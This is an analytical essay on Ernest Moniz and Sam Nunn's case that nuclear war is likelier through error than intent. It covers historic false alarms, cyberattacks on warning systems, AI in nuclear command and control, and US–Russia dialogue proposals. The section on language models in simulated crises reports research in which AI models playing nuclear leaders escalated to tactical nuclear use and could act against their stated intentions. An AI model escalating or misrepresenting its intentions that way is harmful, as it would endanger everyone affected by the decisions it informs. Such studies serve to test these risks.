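# Ernest Moniz and Sam Nunn on Emerging Technologies and the Risk of Nuclear War

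## The 2019 essay "The Return of Doomsday" and its argument

Ernest Moniz, a physicist, was US energy secretary from 2013 to 2017. Sam Nunn represented Georgia in the US Senate for 24 years and chaired its Armed Services Committee for part of that time. Since 2018 they have argued together that nuclear war is now more likely to start by error than by design. They have worked from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit that Nunn founded with the media owner Ted Turner in 2001. Nunn ran it until 2017 and Moniz from then until 2025, according to NTI (2025). They co-chaired its board while Moniz ran it, and Ray Rothrock, a business leader, has since succeeded Nunn as chair. They also convene the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group (EASLG), at first with Des Browne of Britain, Wolfgang Ischinger of Germany and Igor Ivanov of Russia. The group, which the European Leadership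 Network's *Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group (EASLG)* calls an "independent and informal initiative", brings together former and serving officials to draft non-binding proposals. Ivanov is no longer among the conveners in NTI's *Statement by the EASLG*, which 50 other dignitaries from 14 countries joined. Moniz and Nunn wrote the 2019 essay by themselves.

### How a country learns that it is under attack

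An early-warning system is the set of satellites, radars and computers that report an incoming missile attack. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, described the American system for the Armed Services Committee, of which Nunn was then a member. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor shortly after launch, and ground radars detect the missile itself some minutes later. The two kinds of sensor depend on different physics, so officers can check one against the other.

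A missile fired from Soviet territory would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and one fired from a submarine off the coast much less. Detection, checking and conference calls use up part of that time. The leader's decision time is the minutes left between a warning and the last moment to respond before the missiles land, and it can be very short. William Odom, a military aide in the Carter White House, once took a night call about a submarine missile off Oregon that did not exist. He told his superior that the call made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", as the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* recounts.

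The first missiles to land might destroy a country's own missiles or its nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, procedures, communications and equipment through which leaders learn of an attack and order or withhold nuclear use. A leader who fears that loss has a reason to respond before impact, on a warning alone. Strategic stability is the condition in which that fear stays small, rivals manage their relations in peacetime, and neither has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first.

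Moniz and Nunn set out their thesis in a Bloomberg View article, which NTI (2018) dates to 1 February 2018 and Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted. They argued that "a fateful error" was the most likely trigger of a nuclear catastrophe, ahead of deliberate aggression. They noted that leaders had already received false warnings, that nine states now had nuclear weapons, and that a hacker might plant a false alarm and pin it on an innocent country. They also objected to the Trump administration's plan to widen the range of attacks that might draw a nuclear response. If that range included a cyberattack on the power grid, blaming the wrong country for the attack could lead to a mistaken nuclear response.

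### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US–Canadian headquarters that processes warnings, showed a mass Soviet attack of 1,400 missiles, according to a later count by the National Security Archive. The same picture appeared at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, and at two Pentagon command posts. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says the pattern looked like an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and at least ten fighters took off.

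The false alarm came from test software simulating a Soviet attack, which had somehow reached the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that a distortion. After months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that the precise failure could not be replicated, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Officers dismissed the alarm after checking the satellites and radars, which had detected no launches.

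The false alarms of June 1980 had a more mundane cause, a failing chip. NORAD constantly sent its command posts test messages reporting zero missiles, to prove that the lines worked, and the chip began putting 2s in place of some of the zeros. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine missiles on their way, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Crews started their bombers' engines. But the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and displays at different command posts showed different attacks. Hart and Goldwater found that within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault and set off the alarm again.

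A well-known story about Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, may date from that June night. Odom woke him to report 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200, and called off the alarm a minute before Brzezinski meant to phone the president. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dated the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

Russia's case is from 25 January 1995, when American and Norwegian scientists launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway's advance notice never reached the Russian radar crews. On their screens the rocket resembled a Trident, an American submarine missile, and a single Trident exploding at high altitude could have blinded the radars ahead of a larger attack. The crews ruled out an attack within minutes, when tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

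Accounts differ on how close the 1995 incident came to disaster. NTI's *When Yeltsin Reached for the Nuclear Briefcase* describes submarines scrambling and Boris Yeltsin deciding to stand down. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) pairs such accounts with the view of Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, who doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day. Podvig says that Russian procedure is to wait for actual detonations, that the system is not built to launch in response to a single missile, and that he would rate the incident about 3 out of 10. His account is more convincing because it rests on how the system works and on people who knew it at the time. The incident is therefore good evidence that a routine notice can go astray, but not that war was close.

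In all three cases, a false warning arose from a cause nobody had planned for, and people caught it by checking a second source of data. The cases don't show that error is more likely than aggression, because that would also require an estimate of how often leaders come close to using nuclear weapons on purpose, which the 2018 article doesn't give.

### From a stray aircraft to a nuclear exchange

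Eighteen months later, *The Return of Doomsday* (Moniz and Nunn, 2019), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, turned the thesis into a story set in 2020. Russia is holding a large exercise in Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic between Poland and Lithuania. A NATO observer aircraft strays over the border and a Russian missile brings it down. An air-defence crew would have to fire on an intruder that it could have warned by radio or escorted out, which is easier to imagine during a tense exercise. Still, a shootdown need not lead to military escalation. When Turkey, a NATO member, shot down a Russian bomber near the Syrian border in November 2015, Russia responded with economic sanctions.

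In the essay's scenario, NATO sends air squadrons and warships, and each side warns that it may use nuclear weapons to protect its vital interests. The mobilisation becomes dangerous only if each government mistakes the other's precautions for preparations to attack. If commanders could telephone one another to explain what they were moving and why, they might stop the escalation at this point.

Then comes the oddest link. A cyberattack "of unknown origin" feeds Russia's warning system a false picture of NATO aircraft heading for the bases in Kaliningrad. Somebody must have both the access and the motive to do this, and must do it during the crisis. The fake also has to survive comparison with other sensors, as the false attacks of 1979 and 1980 did not. Local radars, pilots in the air and observers on the coast could all report that no such raid was coming. (The evidence on whether anyone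 could hack such a system belongs to the next section.)

In the scenario, Moscow has minutes to confirm the raid, fails to, and fires conventional cruise missiles at NATO's Baltic airfields. NATO bombs Kaliningrad in return. This step assumes Russia's leaders would rather strike first than absorb a first blow. But the imagined raid is a conventional attack on regional bases that Russia's main nuclear forces would survive, so Moscow could wait to see whether any bombs fell. NATO governments did wait in November 2022, when a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. Early press reports blamed Russia, but NATO judged that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile.

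Once real missiles have landed on both sides in the scenario, the false warning hardly matters. Russia sees reinforcements arriving, fears an invasion of Kaliningrad and fires a low-yield nuclear weapon at nuclear storage bunkers on a NATO airfield, hoping to shock the alliance into a settlement. Western analysts call this strategy "escalate to de-escalate". This step depends on Russia's leaders believing in the strategy, and Moniz and Nunn concede that Russian officials and academics often deny that they do. A ceasefire offer, or a credible promise not to invade, could remove Russia's motive for the strike.

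The last step is a nuclear exchange, which requires NATO to respond with nuclear weapons and Russia to respond in turn. "The Return of Doomsday" claims that any nuclear use would "almost certainly" lead to more. That may be right, but there is no precedent, since no one has used a nuclear weapon in a war where both sides had them. NATO could also respond with only conventional weapons.

From the cruise missiles onwards, the story involves no technical faults. Leaders choose what to do, including using a nuclear weapon first. The contrast between error and aggression is therefore too simple for the essay's own example, in which an error gives frightened leaders a reason to act and they then escalate deliberately. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, allows for this mixture. The routes to war in his Harvard lecture include false alarms and accidents, but also a leader who believes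 that limited nuclear use would stave off a devastating defeat and deter any reply.

### Three causes of instability

Moniz and Nunn think the story has become plausible for three reasons: arms control is decaying, new weapons and cyberattack have arrived, and Russia and the West have stopped talking. They argue that each, in a different way, either shortens decision time or makes a first strike look more likely.

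Arms control works mostly by shaping what each side expects of the other. Treaties limited what each side could deploy and let inspectors count it. Without them, Moniz and Nunn write, military planners assume the worst. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, Russia suspended its part in the treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 2007, and the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 2019. That collapse also affects how long leaders have to respond to an attack, because a missile based in Europe can reach Moscow, London or Paris far sooner than one fired from another continent. A leader who expects such a missile to kill the government before it can respond is under pressure to believe the first warning. Moniz and Nunn also foresaw the end of New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' deployed strategic weapons. The presidents extended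 it in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

The essay gives more space to hypersonic weapons than to any other new weapons. These are either gliders, which a rocket carries to the edge of space and which then steer through the upper atmosphere, or very fast cruise missiles. Moniz and Nunn mention a speed of more than five times that of sound, but ordinary ballistic missiles already exceed that. One that covers 10,000 kilometres in half an hour averages about sixteen times the speed of sound. Hypersonic weapons differ in their path. Ground radar cannot detect objects below the horizon, so a low-flying weapon comes into view later, and because it can turn, the defender does not know what it is aimed at. It may also carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and nobody can tell which from a radar track. A defender with working infrared satellites would still see the rocket go up,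 but would have less time to work out where the weapon is going.

China, Russia and India had all built up the means to attack satellites by 2019, and Moniz and Nunn feared that the United States and Russia "could be blinded in the early stages of a conflict". According to figures from the National Security Archive, American radars of the early 1960s offered about 15 minutes' warning of a Soviet missile attack, and the satellites that followed offered 25 to 30. Losing the satellites would therefore remove something like half of the warning time. It would also remove the cross-check that exposed past false alarms, since a radar operator who saw a strange echo would have no infrared data to compare it with. Destroying a warning satellite might also look like the start of a nuclear strike, whatever the attacker intended.

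Cyberattacks reduce usable decision time, because officers must spend minutes deciding whether to trust their own screens. Lost dialogue has a similar effect, because a leader who cannot ask the other side what it is doing has to guess, and after years of hostility will probably guess badly. NATO suspended practical cooperation in its council with Russia in April 2014, and Congress barred the US military from cooperating with Russia's. Moniz and Nunn call this disconnect unprecedented even by the standards of the Cold War, when American and Soviet commanders spoke regularly. Most of their proposals are meant to repair it.

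The mechanisms are sound, but the essay doesn't quantify any of them. It doesn't estimate how many minutes of decision time a Russian or American president would lose to a hypersonic weapon, or how much more readily a leader would believe a warning after five years without talks.

### The highest risk since 1962?

Moniz and Nunn write that the risk of a US–Russian confrontation involving nuclear use was higher in 2019 than at any time since the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. They give no numerical estimate of the risk for any year, but make the strong claim that a major conflict or nuclear escalation is "disturbingly plausible—perhaps even likely" unless the two governments act.

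Other periods may have been more dangerous than 2019. In 1983 the Soviet leadership appears to have feared an American attack, and a secret US review of 1990 concluded that Washington might have inadvertently put relations "on a hair trigger", according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). The essay doesn't explain why 2019 was worse. The autumn of 2022 also looks more dangerous. Bunn reports that US agencies then put the chance of Vladimir Putin using nuclear weapons in Ukraine at 50% if Ukraine's counteroffensive came to threaten Crimea. John F. Kennedy's own guess for 1962 was one in three.

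Kennedy was guessing during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and there was no such crisis in 2019. The yearly risk of nuclear war is roughly the chance of a crisis multiplied by the chance that a crisis escalates to nuclear war. Moniz and Nunn make a fair case that escalation had become more likely, but they would need both probabilities to rank the risk in 2019 against the risk in 1962.

Their scenario doesn't supply the missing number either, and its vividness can mislead. If, to use invented odds, each of the six links (shootdown, mobilisation, faked warning, conventional strikes, limited nuclear strike, exchange) had an even chance of following from the one before, every step would be quite believable, but the whole chain would have only a one in 64 chance. If each link instead had an independent 17% chance, the chance of the whole chain would fall to about one in 41,000.

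But the links are connected. The same hostility that makes a crew quick to shoot also makes governments quick to mobilise and leaders quick to believe a warning, and a hacker who wanted a war would wait for such a moment. Suppose (again, with invented numbers) that relations are calm in nine years out of ten, when each link has a 10% chance, and terrible in the tenth, when each has an 80% chance. The average for each link is still 17%, but in the terrible year the chance of all six happening is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%. Spread over all ten years, that is 2.6% a year, or one in 38, roughly a thousand times the figure for unconnected links.

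A sceptic who multiplies small odds can therefore badly understate the danger. The Kaliningrad scenario is also only one of many paths to nuclear war, and their chances add up. Bunn points out that even a one-in-a-thousand annual risk mounts over the long term, and over a century it comes to about 9.5%. These points don't justify the comparison with 1962, but they do make finding flaws in one scenario a weak way to refute the essay.

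### Is deterrence sturdier than this?

In *The restraining effect of nuclear deterrence*, an analysis for the think tank Defense Priorities, D'Ambruoso (2023) accepts that weapons and sensors have changed but argues that the politics have not. In his view, leaders still do not believe they could win a nuclear war, and they stop well short of fighting a nuclear rival because they fear losing control of the conflict. His main example is Ukraine. Russia has made repeated nuclear threats but has been wary of attacking Ukraine's supply lines at their source in NATO countries, although those supplies did much to stall its invasion. NATO has kept its own forces out of the fighting.

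This is strong evidence against the second half of the Kaliningrad story, in which Moscow fires cruise missiles at NATO airfields because of an unconfirmed warning. In the real war, with far more at stake and far more provocation, Moscow was careful not to hit NATO territory openly. It is weaker evidence against the faked warning itself. Deterrence restrains leaders who believe that holding back will keep the peace, and D'Ambruoso's cases don't cover leaders who have lost that reason because they believe the attack is already under way.

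People have read the record of false alarms in opposite ways since 1980. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had in no way brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people had corrected the machines' errors, though they expected more false alerts. Congress's auditors at GAO were more worried. They wrote in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis, and later told Congress that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". According to the National Security Archive's summary of his work, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that if the Soviets had been testing missiles at that moment, or if there had been a serious confrontation with Moscow, jumpier officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse.

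Sagan's point is the best reply to D'Ambruoso, because the most fully documented alarms came outside any acute confrontation. But there were also false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis, some involving NORAD, and nobody launched then either. This weakens Sagan's point somewhat, though one crisis is not much evidence either way.

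## Cyberattack and artificial intelligence as sources of nuclear error

The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1995 were accidents, but a hacker who wanted to cause one could try to fool the second sensor as well as the first. In 2016 NTI convened a Cyber-Nuclear Weapons Study Group to examine such attacks on American forces. Moniz, Nunn and Browne chaired the group, and its members included retired generals, former officials and academics. Two NTI staff members, Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer (2018), wrote up its work in *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age*. The three chairs signed the foreword, but members did not have to agree with everything in the report.

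### Routes from a cyberattack to nuclear use

The most direct way a cyberattack could cause a nuclear error is by creating a false warning. In the study group's scenario, NORAD's screens fill with incoming missiles in the middle of the night, at a time of high tension with Russia. The president knows that someone may have hacked the system but has no time to find out, and the United States could lose much of its nuclear force by waiting. An attacker might tamper with an infrared sensor in the supply chain or feed false alerts into the computers that carry warnings. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer think the most likely culprit is a non-state group or a third country, presumably because Russia would gain nothing by provoking a launch against itself.

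They say this could "absolutely" happen, but their two precedents are accidents. One is the faulty chip of 1980, and the other is from 1983, when the Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for five missiles. Both accidents show that warning computers can report an attack that isn't happening, but not that an outsider could get into them. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer acknowledge that nobody had publicly disclosed a cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system.

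A state planning a real attack would be more likely to blind the sensors than to fool them. Blinding can also cause an error in a purely conventional war, because some American satellites serve both conventional and nuclear forces, and an enemy might disable one only to hamper conventional operations.

An attacker could also cut the links between leaders and their forces. In 2010 a hardware failure cut off contact with 50 nuclear missiles in Wyoming for about 45 minutes, and a cyberattack could perhaps have done the same. A president who fears losing contact with the missiles has a reason to launch them while orders can still get through. Losing contact with the other side is also dangerous. In another of the group's scenarios, Russian commanders receive an unlikely warning of American missiles and try to reach their American counterparts, but their communications are down. They know that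 hackers have been probing their systems but can't tell whether the warning is real.

Malicious code hidden in a weapon's components could make a government doubt that its weapons would work. A false but credible claim to have planted such code could raise the same doubt. In the most extreme case, which Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer rate the least likely, a government losing confidence in its arsenal might feel that it must use its weapons or lose them. It might equally decide against starting a war because its weapons might fail.

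Finally, the victim may blame the wrong country. Tracing an intrusion can take weeks or months, and leaders in a crisis will suspect the rival they are already facing. A third party that broke into American warning computers during a confrontation with Russia would at first look like Russia. (The group also considered hackers who disable base security so that thieves can steal an American bomb in Europe, but that would be a failure of security, not a leader's mistake.)

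### Could a hacker defeat the cross-checks?

Officers identified the earlier alarms as false by comparing sensors, so the danger of a cyberattack depends largely on whether a hacker could corrupt that comparison. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider thinks writers on the subject have assumed too much about what hackers can do. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), she calls current understanding of the danger "inchoate at best and misguided at worst" and looks instead at how states build their networks. A modern warning system uses many kinds of sensors. A hacker would have to break into each kind separately, and the computers that combine the data can discard a reading that the others contradict.

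But the data all flow into a small number of processing centres. Someone who altered them there could make satellites and radar both appear to show an attack that neither had detected. Schneider considers data manipulation the most dangerous kind of cyberattack, partly because operators who discover it may stop trusting anything on their screens. She admits that gaining access is difficult, but expects techniques for injecting code by radio to make it easier.

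This is reasoning from network design, and nobody is known to have carried out such an attack. It offers a believable mechanism for the faked warning Moniz and Nunn describe. It also gives reason to doubt the suspicion of non-state attackers, because a small group that wanted two nuclear powers to fight would probably lack the skill and access to forge the evidence. The most likely forger is a capable state with an interest in a war between other countries, and few states are likely to fit that description.

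Better security would help, but Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer argue that it could never be enough. They rely on a 2013 finding by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, that the United States could not be confident its critical computer systems would work under attack from a sophisticated opponent. The Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review described nuclear command and control as still "assured and effective". Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because the government keeps the test results secret.

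The study group's remedies assume that nuclear systems may already have been hacked. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer recommend keeping some non-digital equipment and using different suppliers, so that a single flaw cannot disable everything. They also want states to agree not to hack one another's nuclear systems. They put the most weight on giving leaders more time to decide, which makes sense because extra minutes protect against a false warning whether a hacker, a faulty chip or a cloud caused it.

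The group disagreed about "decide under attack", a policy meant to gain time. Under it, a president who received a warning could order a response that would go ahead only after a delay, perhaps ten hours, and perhaps only once someone had confirmed the attack and identified the attacker. The president could cancel the order if no warheads landed. Critics in the group warned that a president might give such an order too readily, that cancelling it might fail, and that news of it could provoke the other side to strike. If the president died during the delay, the order might also go ahead with nobody left to reconsider it. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer recommend only further study of the policy.

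### What players did with hacked arsenals

There are no real cases that show how leaders would react to a cyberattack on their nuclear forces, so Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a wargame, reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. It had 580 players, most of them senior professionals, in 115 teams of four to six. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear state in a dispute with an equal rival over a border region. In the first scenario the rival stirs up a revolt and seizes the region. In the second it invades and mobilises its nuclear forces.

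Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned teams to four conditions. Some teams had a cyberweapon that could probably stop the rival from launching its nuclear weapons, some learned that the rival had the same weapon against them, some had both the weapon and the vulnerability, and some had neither. The researchers made the cyberweapon stronger than any likely to exist, so that if it made no difference to the players, a realistic one would be unlikely to either.

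| Team's position | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberweapon only | 41% | 21% |
| Cyberweapon and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9% did, and all of them had a cyberweapon. Teams that had the vulnerability but no cyberweapon were the least likely to go on alert in the second scenario, and many of their players said the vulnerability had made them more cautious. They doubted that their own weapons would work. These results give little support to the fear that a government shaken by such a vulnerability would rush to use its arsenal, even though the cyber threat was unrealistically powerful.

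In the second scenario, 82% of the teams that had the cyberweapon and no vulnerability used it. Schneider and colleagues think that confidence in the weapon also encouraged these teams to target the rival's nuclear forces by other means. Moniz and Nunn worry mostly about the victim of a cyberattack, but the game suggests that they should worry at least as much about the attacker.

One finding does support Moniz and Nunn's fear of accidents. Some vulnerable teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate by giving launch authority to lower-ranking commanders or automatic systems. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons for a successful attack on the command network, even if no nuclear attack had occurred. Under that order, a hacker could start a nuclear war without creating a false warning of a missile attack.

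The game did not test the false-warning route, though. Players learned correctly that their command system had a weakness, but they never faced a convincing false warning of an attack with five minutes to respond. They had about three hours for both scenarios and no live opponent to answer their moves. Since 9% of at most 115 teams is about ten, the differences in nuclear use depend on very few decisions. Players in any wargame also know that nobody will die, which might make them bolder or more careful than a real cabinet.

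### Artificial intelligence enters the argument

Moniz and Nunn addressed AI later than cyberattack. The 2018 foreword and their 2019 and 2020 essays don't mention it, and a 2021 article refers only to digital and automated technologies. By February 2025, the group statements included it. The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's *Three Essential Steps for Reversing the Slide to Nuclear War* (2025) states that cyber-threats and AI "have compounded the risk of nuclear conflagration". Moniz raised the matter himself that month in an interview with *The National*, an Abu Dhabi newspaper. The EFI Foundation, the energy policy organisation he runs, reported in a notice titled *Moniz speaks with The National on AI's Potential Use* that he was concerned about AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons.

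A year later the EASLG, NTI and three other organisations issued a more specific joint statement, the European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026). It names attack warning, threat assessments and decision-making as areas where AI might do harm. It is also more cautious, saying that AI "could exacerbate" the risk, whereas the 2025 statement said AI was already doing so. The caution is an improvement, because neither statement gives an example of AI having increased the danger or explains how it would. Both also carry dozens of signatures, so they are poor evidence of what Moniz and Nunn themselves think about the details.

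### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

The usual safeguard is to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person, not a machine, must decide to use a nuclear weapon. That rule covers only the last step of a long process. Before a president decides, sensors have collected data, software has sorted it, officers have judged it, and someone has prepared a briefing. An error at any of these stages can reach the president, even if the president fully controls the final choice.

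Suppose software combines the satellite and radar data and reports a 95% probability of attack. The president can refuse to act on that number, but can't inspect the raw tracks or find out in five minutes how the software arrived at it. Officers might not be able to either. In June 1980 they distrusted the alarm partly because different command posts showed different attacks. Software that reconciled the data before anyone saw them might have removed that clue.

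NTI's staff studied this problem in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025). They asked six questions of 32 experts on nuclear security and technology, including former military commanders, weapons scientists and officials. They conclude that a human in the loop is "necessary but insufficient", because new technologies can corrupt the information the human relies on. Several interviewees saw the president's information itself as a target, and feared "good decisions based on bad information".

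An attacker could mislead a leader without touching the warning system. A faked recording of a trusted adviser could reach the leader over an ordinary phone, or false reports could persuade a president that the armed forces were unready or disloyal. One interviewee worried about briefings written by a language model. A detailed, polished briefing normally means that subordinates have spent time thinking about the subject. If a machine can produce one instantly, the president may assume that human judgment has gone into it when none has.

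Attackers could also target the people who run the arsenal. Phones, apps and data brokers now reveal where people are and what might upset or tempt them, and software can use those records to tailor messages to thousands of individuals. A rule about who makes the final decision would not protect against the kind of campaign Shaw and colleagues imagine, which distracts or harasses missile crews without attacking the missiles.

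These mechanisms are plausible, but interviews can't establish how likely any of them is. Shaw and colleagues cite "several" or "multiple" interviewees without saying how many of the 32 accepted each point, and they state that the study is not a consensus. They also interviewed Moniz, Browne, and Rothrock, who later became NTI's chair. The study is therefore not independent support for Moniz's view, although it explains that view far better than the statements he signed do.

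Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that present AI could amplify the blind spots of human judgment, speed up escalation and overload leaders with information. The extra information would be of little use if leaders had no time to read it.

### The case for AI in warning and planning

AI might also prevent the kind of error that Moniz and Nunn fear. Shaw and colleagues' interviewees frequently raised this possibility. Software can compare readings from far more sensors than a human crew can, and spot one that doesn't fit. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, likewise thinks AI could improve how officers process, verify and present warning data. Schneider adds that AI can keep a warning picture usable when some sensors have failed, which would make blinding attacks less effective. If better software could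 rule out a false alarm in one minute instead of four, the president would have three more minutes to decide.

Machine-learning systems are hard to train for this task because they learn from examples, and there are none of a large nuclear attack. Developers would have to invent the data, and a system that performs well on invented attacks may misread a real event that nobody imagined, such as sunlight on clouds. Shaw and colleagues suggest having several different models vote. If three models each raised a false alarm 1% of the time, and their errors were unrelated, two or more would do so together only about 0.03% of the time. But models trained on the same invented data might make the same mistake, and then the vote would add almost nothing. The sensor cross-checks have the same weakness, since agreement is reassuring only when the sources are independent.

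In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, Lin (2025) sees benefits in using AI to predict when equipment needs maintenance and to plan operations, but finds significant risks in nuclear systems generally, some of them inherent in machine learning. He calls for meaningful human control and for each country to judge the risks of AI as part of its whole nuclear posture. Posture matters a great deal for warning, because a country that plans to launch before impact needs a far more reliable alarm than one that can absorb a first strike and still retaliate.

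Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, took a similar position. He strongly advocated AI elsewhere in the armed forces, but in 2019 he called nuclear command and control the "one area where I pause". Keeping that area separate is difficult because, as Schneider explains, the same sensors and processing centres increasingly serve both conventional and nuclear missions. AI that an armed force adopts for ordinary intelligence work can therefore end up affecting nuclear warning without anyone having decided that it should.

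### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested what AI does when it makes the decisions itself. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear states. On each turn, a model announced its intentions and then chose an action from a ladder that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could contradict the announcement. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 games. Full strategic attacks were rare, but no model chose to give way. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline, which gives some reason to doubt that AI will help leaders who are short of time.

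Other results suggest that this behaviour isn't fixed. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier game in which five models chose among 27 actions during a simulated 14-day crisis. All five were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes nuclear, but two simple, non-technical changes to the game greatly reduced it. In another set of tests, Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

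The 95% figure comes from three models in one game, and all three are now well behind the best available. It does not estimate what would happen in a real crisis, where no government proposes to let a language model make the president's decisions. The more immediate danger is that a frightened person takes a model's advice, which these experiments did not test because they involved no people. Testing it would require repeating the cabinet game with human teams, giving some of them an AI adviser and a false warning, and recording which teams launched.

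### What governments have promised

The United States made the broadest promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which committed it to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the rule to warning and assessment, where most of the dangers described above would arise. The promise doesn't specify how well the person must understand what the software has done, or how much time they must have to check it.

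The understanding between the United States and China is narrower. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, as speakers recalled at the *PONI Live Debate* of CSIS, a Washington think tank. This was a political declaration with no means of verification, and it did not cover AI in early warning. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with former officials, treats it as "only the starting point".

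Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that, in China's account, the two countries would keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. As Bessent described it, the agreement would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but it would require only that a human be "involved" in a decision, not that a human make it.

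## The programme for US–Russia dialogue and what became of it

Most of what Moniz and Nunn have proposed requires the United States and Russia to talk, even when one of them has just done something outrageous. In 2019 Moniz and Nunn complained that the West treated dialogue as "a reward to be earned by good behavior" rather than as a necessity. If war is most likely to start by error, a government that stops talking to punish the other loses its best way to correct a mistake when it most needs it.

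Moniz and Nunn wanted the United States and the European Union to keep their Ukraine sanctions until there was substantial movement on Ukraine, and Washington to keep its sanctions over election interference until the interference had reliably stopped. NATO would keep its reinforced posture, including the rotating forces in the Baltic states, while honouring its 1997 promise not to station nuclear weapons on the territory of its new eastern members. They also asked Congress to let presidents lift sanctions that had achieved their purpose, arguing that Russia has little incentive to change if it can never get out of the "penalty box".

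### The proposals and the reasons for them

Trump had little to offer a Russian negotiator because Congress had written sanctions into law and distrusted his dealings with Moscow. Moniz and Nunn's programme therefore begins with a liaison group in Washington, in which congressional leaders and committee chairs would meet senior officials to discuss Russia, nuclear dangers and NATO. If the administration refused, they wanted Congress to set up the group anyway and call officials to hearings.

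American and Russian diplomats had begun talks on "strategic security" after Trump and Putin met in Osaka in June 2019. Moniz and Nunn wanted senior officers to join the talks, and they wanted the United States, NATO and Russia to restart a crisis-management dialogue that included their nuclear commanders. A commander's explanation of why bombers have just left their usual base is easier to believe if the officer hearing it has met him.

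Moniz and Nunn asked for the full five-year extension of New START, which would preserve the last limits and inspections until 2026. In their second *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Sleepwalking Toward the Nuclear Precipice* (Moniz and Nunn, 2020), they proposed that Joe Biden extend the treaty, announce a voluntary cut in deployed strategic weapons from the permitted 1,550 to about 1,400 by the end of 2021, and urge Russia to match it. This cut of just under 10% would not have needed a new treaty, and the existing inspections could have helped each side check the other. They also warned against making the next negotiation too broad to finish before the extension ran out.

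Moniz and Nunn proposed red lines against cyberattacks on nuclear facilities, command systems and early-warning systems, because such an attack could produce a false warning. Neither essay explains how to verify compliance. This is a serious gap, because a spy reading a warning computer's data may need much the same access as a saboteur changing it.

For space, they suggested a pilot project. The two countries would agree on what information to exchange about their activities in orbit and how to exchange it, and might later build guidelines on that.

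Missile defence was a harder problem. Russia worries that American defences could one day stop the missiles that survived an American first strike, which gives it a reason to fire early. Moniz and Nunn thought a new treaty could not get the two-thirds Senate vote it would need. They instead proposed visits to defence sites and written understandings that neither country would build enough defences to threaten the other's deterrent.

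They also questioned the nuclear weapons that both countries base forward in Europe. An enemy would want to destroy these weapons early in a war, so their owner might feel pressure to use them early. Terrorists might also try to steal them. In 2020 they added a proposal for a moratorium on American and Russian land-based intermediate-range missiles west of the Urals.

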